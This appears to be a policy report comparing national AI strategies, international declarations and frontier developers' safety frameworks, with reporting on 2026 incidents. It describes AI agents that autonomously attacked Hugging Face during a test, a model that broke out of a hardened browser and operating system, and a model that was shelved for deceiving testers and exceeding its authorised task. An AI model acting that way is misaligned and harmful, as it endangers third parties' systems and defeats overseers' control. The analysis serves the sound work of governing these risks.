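In AI, unlike nuclear power, companies have most of the best equipment and many of the leading researchers. A public programme that competed with them on the same questions would probably waste money. It would do better to fund work that a company would keep secret or has a commercial reason to avoid, such as independent studies of how often safeguards fail. Researchers would need access to the companies' models, and the government could make that access a condition of its other help, including threat warnings and space in secure data centres.

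## What do national strategies commit to?

Governments outside the United States have promised many of these measures, but few have made them compulsory for the companies that build frontier models. The European Union and South Korea have, and China has binding rules for AI services open to the public. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| | Main text | Body in charge of safety | Money named for safety | Duties on frontier developers |
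|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | AI for All, June 2026 | Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | None |
| Australia | National AI Plan, December 2025, and safety priorities, July 2026 | AI Safety Institute and several ministers | A$29.9 million | None yet, but ministers promise a duty of care |
| United Kingdom | National AI Strategy, 2021 | AI Security Institute | £100 million to start its predecessor, 2023 | None |
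| European Union | AI Act, in force since August 2024 | The European Commission's AI Office | None in the Act | Yes, with large fines |
| China | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Cyberspace Administration of China | None in the framework | Yes, for public services |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Ministry of Science and ICT | None in the Act | Yes, with small fines |
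| Japan | AI Promotion Act, May 2025 | AI Safety Institute | None in the Act | None with penalties |

### Canada

The Government of Canada's *AI for All*, formally called *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), is a general strategy with a chapter on safety. The first of its six pillars, on protecting Canadians and their democracy, fills three of the 50 pages. The others deal with skills, adoption by businesses, computing infrastructure, the growth of Canadian companies and foreign alliances.

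The main safety measure in Canada's strategy is C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which will track new risks, do technical research and evaluate models. The government also promises new laws on privacy and online safety, work on labelling AI-generated content, and a certification scheme to help people recognise trustworthy products. It will "proactively work with" frontier companies to protect Canadians and critical systems from cyber and national security threats.

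Ministers plan to spend far more on growth than on the safety institute. Their plans include C$500 million each for loans to small businesses that adopt AI, regional adoption programmes, and a fund for promising technology companies, plus C$700 million for computing power for smaller firms. These four programmes total C$2.2 billion, 44 times the institute's C$50 million. A programme to help artists and other creators use AI also gets C$50 million.

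The comparison is a little unfair, since computers cost more than testers and a privacy law costs the treasury very little, so the targets are better evidence of the government's priorities. The strategy aims for 60% of Canadian businesses to be using AI by 2034, up from 12%, and for AI adoption to help create up to 250,000 jobs by 2031. None of the safety measures has a deadline or a measurable target. Nearly every action begins with "Canada will", so it is often unclear which minister or agency is responsible.

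The case for safety in Canada's strategy is that people won't adopt a technology they distrust. Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI in a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, and half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. The need for public trust is a good reason to act on harms people notice, such as deepfakes and unsafe chatbots, but a weaker reason to prepare for an accident inside a foreign developer's test laboratory, which may never affect trust in Canada.

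An earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, would have regulated high-impact AI systems, but it lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament. The safety chapter of AI for All contains no replacement. The promised privacy and online safety laws would also apply to AI companies, but they cover personal data and harmful content, and neither would require anyone to test a frontier model.

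### Australia

In September 2024 Australia's government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including testing and human oversight. The National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped that approach. Ministers decided to rely on existing laws and regulators, and gave A$29.9 million to a new AI Safety Institute to advise them. Keeping Australians safe was one of the plan's three aims, after capturing the economic opportunities and spreading the benefits.

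Seven months later the government changed course. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced plans for guardrails in a speech in mid-July 2026, and ministers followed it with a list of priorities, which GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* (2026) reproduces:

- The communications minister will legislate a "digital duty of care", which obliges AI companies to build in safety and deal with potential harm in advance.
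- The attorney-general will consult on further privacy reform and develop a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies.
- The employment minister will pursue AI safety at work through a forum of government, employers and unions.
- An assistant treasury minister will examine changes to consumer law, for example to deal with shops that use surveillance to set prices.

Australia's list is more useful than Canada's in one respect, because it names a minister for each item, so Parliament knows whom to ask if nothing happens. But only the duty of care comes with a promise of legislation. That promise partly applies an existing plan to AI companies, since the government had already announced a duty of care for online platforms in November 2024.

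The duty's effect on frontier safety will depend on the bill. A broad duty to prevent foreseeable harm could cover a developer that lets a dangerous model escape from a test. A duty owed only to users would cover a chatbot that encourages self-harm, but probably not an attack on another company's servers. The other priorities concern privacy, work, shopping and government decisions. The AI Safety Institute remains responsible for frontier models. It has begun testing them and has completed a project on the risks of several AI agents interacting, but it has no power to stop a release.

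### The United Kingdom

Britain has the world's best-known government body for testing AI, but no law requires developers to cooperate with it. The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but its government had not introduced them by December 2026.

The risk of relying on goodwill became clear in the autumn. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the AI Security Institute until US agencies had completed their own reviews. Britain regained access after 17 days. The institute had done nothing wrong, and the companies may well have wanted to cooperate, but neither could do much about the request.

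Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should depend less on early access to models. It could help British companies that test and certify AI, a business the government already supports with an £11 million fund, and set requirements for the firms that evaluate AI in critical infrastructure. It could also do more research on how to verify what AI agents and developers are doing. These are sensible uses of its staff, and its free testing software is already popular with other countries' institutes. But the institute exists to find out for the British government what the next frontier model can do before the public gets it, and none of this work would do that.

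UK ministers have been slow to decide on a law. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote to a parliamentary committee on 23 September and promised only to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two weeks later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

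On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that nations must rally behind the principle that humans always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026; transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). He read out part of a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent the day before, which warned that companies now use AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development. The institute said it was highly uncertain how far the process would go.

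Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Prime Minister Burnham wants its members to agree to a "Manchester Compact" that would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI* (2026). The government also plans cybersecurity reviews and legislation at home, but Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that a dedicated AI law will have to wait until the government has tried to reach an international agreement.

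This order makes some sense because the most important developers are American, and the institute might lose the access it has if a British law annoyed them or their government. But a G20 agreement could take years or fail, and the institute would have no legal powers in the meantime. Britain could act alone and require tests of models that companies sell there, much as the European Union has done.

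### The European Union's AI Act and code of practice

Most of the AI Act concerns particular uses of AI, with strict rules for systems such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models. A model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, although the Commission can add smaller models or accept a developer's argument that a larger one poses no such risk.

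The developer of such a model must test it, report serious incidents, reduce any systemic risks, and protect the model and the buildings that house it. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, carry out its own evaluations, order changes and have a model withdrawn from the European market.

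The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. In California, the penalty for failing to report an incident is at most $1 million.

The Act says little about what makes a good evaluation. Independent experts covered much of this in a code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while those that refuse have to convince the AI Office another way. Under the safety and security chapter, signatories write a safety framework, define levels of risk they will not accept, and in most cases bring in independent evaluators before release.

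The code also sets deadlines for incident reports. A signatory has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The code counts the theft of a model's weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, so a signatory has to report it even if nobody has been hurt, which California's SB 53 does not require.

The Act still has two weaknesses. A developer judges the risk of its own model and can release it without the AI Office's approval, so the Commission may step in only after release. The Act also exempts models that a company uses only for research before release. This exemption would probably have covered the research model in the July attack, although a signatory's framework should also deal with internal risks.

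European institutions keep safety and growth in separate documents. The AI Act is almost entirely about risk, while the AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 is mostly about computing power, data, skills and adoption. The Commission hopes to mobilise €200 billion of public and private investment in AI, but there is no equivalent figure for safety.

The wish for growth has also affected the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, but not those for frontier models. Ten months later its president, Ursula von der Leyen, called for slower progress at the frontier, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). The Act allows the Commission to act only against a particular model or company and gives it no general means of slowing development.

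### China

China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers many of the same dangers as the European code. A national committee on cybersecurity standards published the first version in September 2024 and a second a year later. The framework lists risks such as biased data, help with biological and chemical weapons, and people losing control of advanced systems. It is only a guideline, and for each type of risk it recommends technical measures and actions for developers, service providers and users.

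The binding rules are older and have a different emphasis. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has had to register its algorithms and pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. *Trusted AI Partnerships* (2026), by the Dutch research institute Clingendael, notes that the content must also reflect "socialist core values". Passing the assessment is weak evidence that a model is safe in the sense that matters here, because officials may have closely examined its answers about the Communist Party but hardly checked whether it can provide dangerous information about pathogens.

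The 2023 rules do not apply to companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public, so they would not have required a Chinese developer to ask permission before running a test like the one OpenAI ran in July. Unlike British regulators, however, Chinese regulators can block a public service before launch, and developers know this.

China's numerical targets, like Canada's, are about adoption. In August 2025 the State Council set a goal for AI agents and new AI devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027. The safety framework contains no comparable figure.

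### South Korea, Japan and Singapore

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, both promotes and regulates AI. Much of it concerns research, data centres, training data and support for small companies. Its rules on frontier safety apply to models whose training took at least 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Developers of these models must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and have a system for monitoring and responding to incidents.

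South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT can investigate companies and order them to correct violations. The fine for disobeying is at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. No frontier developer would change its plans to avoid a fine that small. The law may still have some effect, because large companies generally dislike defying a direct order from a regulator, but binding rules can differ greatly in force between South Korea and the EU.

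Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 carries no penalties. It set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and asks companies to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give advice. Japan's AI Safety Institute, set up in February 2024, writes guidance and works with other countries on evaluation methods.

Singapore has focused on standards, guidelines and testing, according to Clingendael's *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (2026). This may suit a small country that hopes to attract AI companies and has few frontier developers of its own to regulate. Companies can use its tests to show customers that a product works, but a developer with something to hide can choose not to take them.

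### What 74 strategies have in common

A much larger comparison suggests that the imbalance between growth and safety is common. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched 205 countries and territories and found 95 with a national AI strategy. They excluded documents that were not public or not in English and counted updated strategies separately, which gave them 74 national strategies to analyse, along with three regional ones from the European Union, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries.

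The researchers divided the content of each strategy into goals (what a government wants), approaches (how it means to get there) and principles (the values it promises to respect). They read all the strategies to find recurring ideas, turned these into a list of codes, then reread the strategies and recorded whether each code was present. For every code they marked as present, they copied the supporting passage.

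| Element | Type | Strategies that contain it, out of 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | Approach | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | Principle | 68 |
| Building national capacity | Goal | 61 |
| Becoming a leader in AI | Goal | 59 |
| Human rights | Goal | 23 |
| National security | Goal | 15 |

Fewer than 30 strategies encourage public consultation or focus on laws and regulation. Governments therefore agree much more on research, competitiveness and the language of ethics than on rules that would require ethical behavior. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", in which a government adopts that language without making the commitments. The Dutch strategy fits the general pattern. NL Digital Government lists its aims as competitiveness, less dependence on other countries, and safe and responsible use.

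The coding records only whether a passage exists, so a government that wrote one sentence about privacy scores the same as one that funded a regulator. The low figure for national security may also be misleading because, as Faveri and Bhasin suggest, governments may address AI in separate security strategies. More than half of the documents date from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT appeared, and the search ended in 2025. The results are therefore a good guide to what governments wanted from AI in its earlier years, but are of little use for judging how they have responded to the incidents of 2026.

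Faveri and Bhasin also conclude that strategies are becoming more alike, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they are alike. Support for research and the wish to lead were common from the start, so countries had little room to move closer together. The study also totals codes by year of publication, and those totals depend partly on how many strategies came out each year, which varied from 18 in 2019 to five in 2022. The clearest sign of movement is that strategies mention explainability and reliability more often after 2020, and these are closer to safety engineering than a general promise to be ethical.

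### African governments

African governments have mostly written about AI as a means of development. Kenya aims in its 2025 strategy to become the continent's leading AI hub. In their strategies, Egypt promises to supply local laboratories with new technology, and Zambia stresses inclusion and a fair share of the benefits. Nigeria places more emphasis on using data responsibly in its 2024 strategy.

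Faveri and Bhasin found that African national strategies match their regional strategy more closely than European ones match theirs. The African Union's document covers growth, social problems, education, ethical use and data protection, and only two national goals were missing from it. But a regional strategy this broad is easy to match. The study also excluded documents not written in English, which matters more in Africa than in most regions because many governments there publish in French, Portuguese or Arabic.

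A few African leaders have taken a position on frontier models through international statements. William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa signed the call for control of frontier AI in September 2026, and Sierra Leone signed a declaration in Paris in November. Kenya was also the only African founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes.

The September call asks governments to make sure that every region has scientific capacity and access to trusted evaluation, and warns against widening the gap in access to AI's benefits. This matters to countries without large testing institutes. A health ministry that buys a foreign model, for example, can't do much with a national guideline on testing if nobody in the country can carry out the test. Sharing results from richer countries' institutes would be an inexpensive way to help, although a model tested in English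 may behave differently in Swahili or Hausa.

### International statements

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) listed leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission when it appeared on 21 September. The next day the number of countries was 21, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore. They wrote that AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained access to real-world systems, and they made three requests:

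1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators.
2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give all regions access to expertise.
3. Members of the United Nations should explore a new institution that could set standards, support verification and bring states together when a model crosses an agreed threshold of capability.

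The leaders addressed their request for mandatory testing to companies, which is odd, since only a government can force an unwilling company to test. Albanese and Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, both signed the call, but neither Australia's July priorities nor AI for All would require such a test. The European signatories covered by the AI Act are better placed because it already requires evaluation. The third request is the most ambitious but also the least definite, because the leaders asked states only to explore the idea.

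Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. The United Kingdom, France and Japan joined a narrower group on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists them among nine governments, along with nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

The Paris text is more practical than the September one. Its signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public collection of testing tools. Developers promise to be able to shut down models they control, "including during training and internal use", which would cover a test like the one in July. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The parties agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism would help them share news of serious incidents.

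The declaration sets no dates, budgets or penalties. It commits the parties to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. The authorities in Britain and Canada have set no binding standards for frontier models, so this commitment will have little effect there until they do.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) calls on the government to use Britain's G20 presidency to lead an effort to secure global guardrails against the loss of control over AI. It argues that this effort needs the support of the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, which makes it a more promising place for such a deal than a meeting of willing countries. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could weaken the text or block it. Donald Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that the United States opposes "any form of robust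 regulation", according to Bloomberg.

Whether Britain needs an agreement that includes both the United States and China depends on the risk. The European Union has shown that a large market can impose duties on American developers without the US government's consent, because the companies want European customers. This works for models they sell, but it does much less about models that a company in California or Beijing uses only internally, which was the kind of use the institute's letter to Burnham addressed. For that risk, Chatham House is probably right that an agreement without the United States and China would leave out most of the laboratories that matter.

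## What do companies' safety plans contain, and do companies keep to them?

American law imposes few duties on frontier developers, so the companies' own safety frameworks govern most of what they do internally. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and by 2025 twelve developers had one. A framework should set out in advance what a company will do when a model becomes dangerous, because the decision is harder under the pressure of a launch.

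### The parts of a framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI was still applying in September 2026, starts by setting out which dangers to track. A capability qualifies if the company can measure it and trace a plausible path from it to severe harm, and if that harm would be new and either immediate or impossible to repair. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The three areas that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up its own development.

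OpenAI studies five more areas, including nuclear weapons and a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards, as "research categories" without setting thresholds for them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a different list, which also includes risk tiers for loss of control and harmful manipulation. Californian and European law seems to have made OpenAI grade dangers that it had chosen not to grade.

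OpenAI sets two thresholds for each area of risk it tracks. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, such as by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It is "Critical" if it creates a danger with no precedent. OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one, even one it never plans to release. The safeguards must address both malicious users and a model that causes harm on its own.

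OpenAI first runs automated tests and compares the results with scores set in advance to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold. Experts can then run slower investigations, such as laboratory studies. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, give it the best available tools, and treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

OpenAI's test results go to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which recommends what to do. Top management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Nobody outside the company has a vote. For major releases, OpenAI publishes the scope and results of the tests and its reasons for going ahead, although it may redact or summarise them.

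OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It would have to confirm the facts, announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully rise. A company can defend such a clause because its caution achieves less once a similar model is freely available. But if every developer had one, the least careful company's safeguards would determine how far the others could lower theirs.

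METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes conditions for halting development. Anthropic's first policy firmly committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

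In February 2026 Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), centres on a safety roadmap and risk reports that outsiders review, with the old safety levels now in an appendix. Outside review is a gain, but the rewrite also shows the basic weakness of a voluntary rule, that the company can change it before having to obey it.

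### From a threshold to a halt

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity shows how a framework should lead from a definition to an action. A model can reach it in either of two ways:

- It finds unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and builds working attacks on them, with no human help.
- It devises and carries out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, when someone has given it only a general goal.

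OpenAI reasons that one person with such a model could break into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI itself, and that defenders would struggle because the attack would be new.

If the Safety Advisory Group finds that a model meets either description, and management agrees, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 no such standard existed. OpenAI wrote that it had no model at that level and expected to update the framework before it had one. So the company would end the halt by writing a standard, and would itself decide how strict to make it.

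OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework doesn't specify how certain the company must be that its safeguards work. For this reason, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", though it welcomed the attention to misaligned models used inside the company.

### How the frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The team, from the research group SaferAI, adapted the criteria from industries with long experience of managing risk, such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, the supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere had the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

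| Area | Median | If a company copied the best promise on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding out what could go wrong | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: measuring risk and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

Across all four areas, a company that copied its competitors' best commitments would score 54%, three times the median. This result is useful because a company can hardly call a commitment impractical when a rival has already made it. The gap is widest in governance, where a developer could borrow methods from banks or airlines without any advance in computer science.

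Most companies scored near zero on looking for dangers not already listed. All of them scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, because they used words such as "severe" without defining them in measurable terms. They mostly addressed loss of control by describing research they hoped to do. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75%. Many of the most important promises, including those about pausing, contain phrases such as "may consider". Stelling and colleagues also found that some promises became weaker in later versions without a clear explanation.

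These scores measure only the written frameworks, and a company may be more careful than its framework requires or may ignore it. Siméon Campos, one of the researchers, had also co-written the model framework from which the team took its criteria. Another group might well have weighted the criteria differently and ranked the companies in a different order. The finding that nearly all companies share certain gaps is more reliable than the ranking. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and several developers have revised their frameworks since.

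In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but note that most AI risk management remains voluntary and that there is little evidence of how well it works in practice.

### The promises of 2023

In 2023, leading AI developers made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, scores the public records of 16 companies against a detailed guide based on those commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

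The researchers gave credit only for what a company had disclosed, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Companies have some reason to keep quiet about their defences. The researchers' main recommendation is therefore that a company that makes a public promise should also publish evidence that others can check, because otherwise nobody can tell whether it kept the promise.

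### Did OpenAI pass its own limit in July?

The attack on Hugging Face raised the question of whether OpenAI's models had already reached the Critical level. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026) quoted several people who thought they had. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model met the definition. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, agreed, based on a plain reading of the text. The models had worked alone over a weekend, tried different approaches and combined several unknown flaws.

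Johnson also saw how OpenAI could dispute this. The first part of the definition requires attacks "of all severity levels", and the flaws in the July attack may not have included the most serious ones, such as those that let an intruder control a computer's operating system. It also requires success against many critical systems. The critics have a better case under the second part, since nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face and they planned the operation themselves. But OpenAI has not defined "novel" or "hardened", and the threshold describes what one model can do, whereas about 700 agents took part in the attack.

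OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions but promised a technical report. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It did not name the more capable research model that had attacked alongside Sol. The public evidence therefore can't show that OpenAI crossed its limit. The limit was worded too loosely for anyone outside the company to settle the matter, which is a serious fault in a rule meant to stop development.

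In February, critics had already accused OpenAI of using GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a High cyber rating, without the protection against misalignment that the same framework requires. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods. The framework mentions this condition in its description of the risk, but not in the safeguard itself, which applies to any "large-scale internal deployment". The critics' reading is closer to the text. OpenAI would find its defence difficult to repeat after July, because its agents had operated alone for days, though it could still argue that a test isn't a deployment.

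Stelling and colleagues note that California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it remains unclear what would count as a violation. A vaguer framework would make a violation harder for the state to prove, so a company acting on legal advice may make fewer precise promises.

### The first Critical model

On 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a new model that had played no part in the July attack. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a wider slowdown, in which the company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. New monitors checked the models' reasoning and actions and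 were meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Staff then had another 30 minutes to show that an urgent alert was false, and were expected to pause the work if they could not.

OpenAI gave Astra the Critical rating on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In expert tests, the model had broken out of a well-defended browser and taken full control of a well-defended operating system, using flaws it had found itself. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited group of organisations received Astra two days later and that ordinary paying customers were to follow within days.

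OpenAI probably followed the purpose of its rule more closely than its exact wording. It delayed valuable work and strengthened its protections before release. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the July incident, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But all these results came from OpenAI itself. The 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse is also a large gap for a determined attacker, so OpenAI also relies on filters and limits who can use the most advanced functions.

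The rule as written was to halt development until a Critical standard existed. Smaller-scale training continued during August, and the large run restarted on 28 August, four days before the formal rating. OpenAI announced the rating and the adequacy of its safeguards together, so there was no period when the rule formally required a halt. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the rewriting was still under way on 18 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI judged Astra by the old definition.

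### Two decisions to hold back

At the end of September OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. People expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). But in tests it did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised task and at reporting honestly what it had done, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, confirmed the decision on 28 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had revealed it.

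This is good evidence that a safety test can stop a commercial product. The decision is more impressive because the Preparedness Framework has no threshold for dishonesty or for exceeding instructions, so OpenAI could have released the model without breaking a published limit. But OpenAI also gave up relatively little by holding the model back. It had launched GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of the month and two other models the week before, and Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* records that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. We do not know whether OpenAI would have made the same choice if a rival had been about to overtake it and it had no replacement nearly ready.

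Anthropic slowed down later than OpenAI. In August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were sound enough to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would not generally release new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

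*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, estimates that the training delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days in its model. This effect is small for a 42-day delay, but plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors have not stopped. The forecast depends on the model's assumptions and covers only the timing of dangerous capabilities, so it excludes any benefit from Anthropic using the delay to make its weights harder to steal.

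OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down without a matching promise from the other. Either company could therefore fear losing its lead, and the industry gained very little time.

### What companies ask of governments

OpenAI now argues that voluntary measures are insufficient. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, set out a four-part policy on 9 September:

1. Congress should pass mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do.
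2. Until it does, states should keep legislating. OpenAI endorsed four Californian bills, on independent safety assessments, AI auditors, young people's use of companion chatbots, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.
3. Frontier developers should agree on standards of their own, with or without government support, starting with the monitoring of models.
4. Countries should adopt compatible methods of measuring capabilities and of deciding when development should slow or stop.

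Lehane, who leads OpenAI's global affairs, wants the national rules to cover only the few well-funded laboratories at the frontier. He wants them to require companies to monitor for misaligned behaviour. If a company's model breaks into another organisation's systems during a test and accesses or damages something important, the company would also have to tell the victim promptly in writing. This notification requirement would have helped Hugging Face, but only once OpenAI knew that its models were responsible.

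Later that month, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would become safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as the ones in those industries.

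Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, as PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports. OpenAI's record gives some support to the second claim. Lehane lists California's SB 53 among the laws OpenAI has supported, although the company originally opposed it. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law would also let developers release a model once the government's testing deadline had passed.

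Lehane replies that frontier laboratories already "largely set their own rules", that democratic standards and independent checks would replace this private system, and that industry standards would complement the law. He also admits that OpenAI changed its mind about some of the state bills because AI's capabilities had jumped. This answers the charge that OpenAI wants to avoid regulation, since a company with that aim would not ask for mandatory rules and audits, but OpenAI could still want to shape those rules. Legislators need the companies' technical knowledge, but they can take it as evidence and write the thresholds, deadlines and penalties themselves.

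### What an industry-wide plan would add

Each of the twelve frameworks defines danger in its own way. If all developers used the same thresholds and tests, customers and regulators could compare their models, and no company could gain an advantage by choosing an easier test. OpenAI's two disputes might also have ended sooner if a shared body had been able to rule on what the disputed wording meant.

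Developers would also learn more from one another's accidents if they shared records of them. Each company sees only its own, but the same mistake can affect several companies, as Irregular's faulty test environment did. Shared records would help most if they included near misses and the number of runs. OpenAI is already designing a system for reporting serious cases of misalignment and hopes it will inform federal rules.

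The third advantage is economic. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. For every 100 chips running a model, about 20 more are needed to monitor it. A rival that doesn't monitor can use all 120 to serve customers or do research. If every company had to monitor, none would have that advantage. Similarly, a pause would provide more time if several companies stopped together. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports "collective action among frontier labs" on the pace of development, combined with government measures that change the companies' incentives.

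Under a voluntary plan, as under a voluntary framework, a company could sign and then cheat, or refuse to sign and take customers from those that did. The signatories would need a way to check on one another and a penalty for leaving, which a government could provide more easily.

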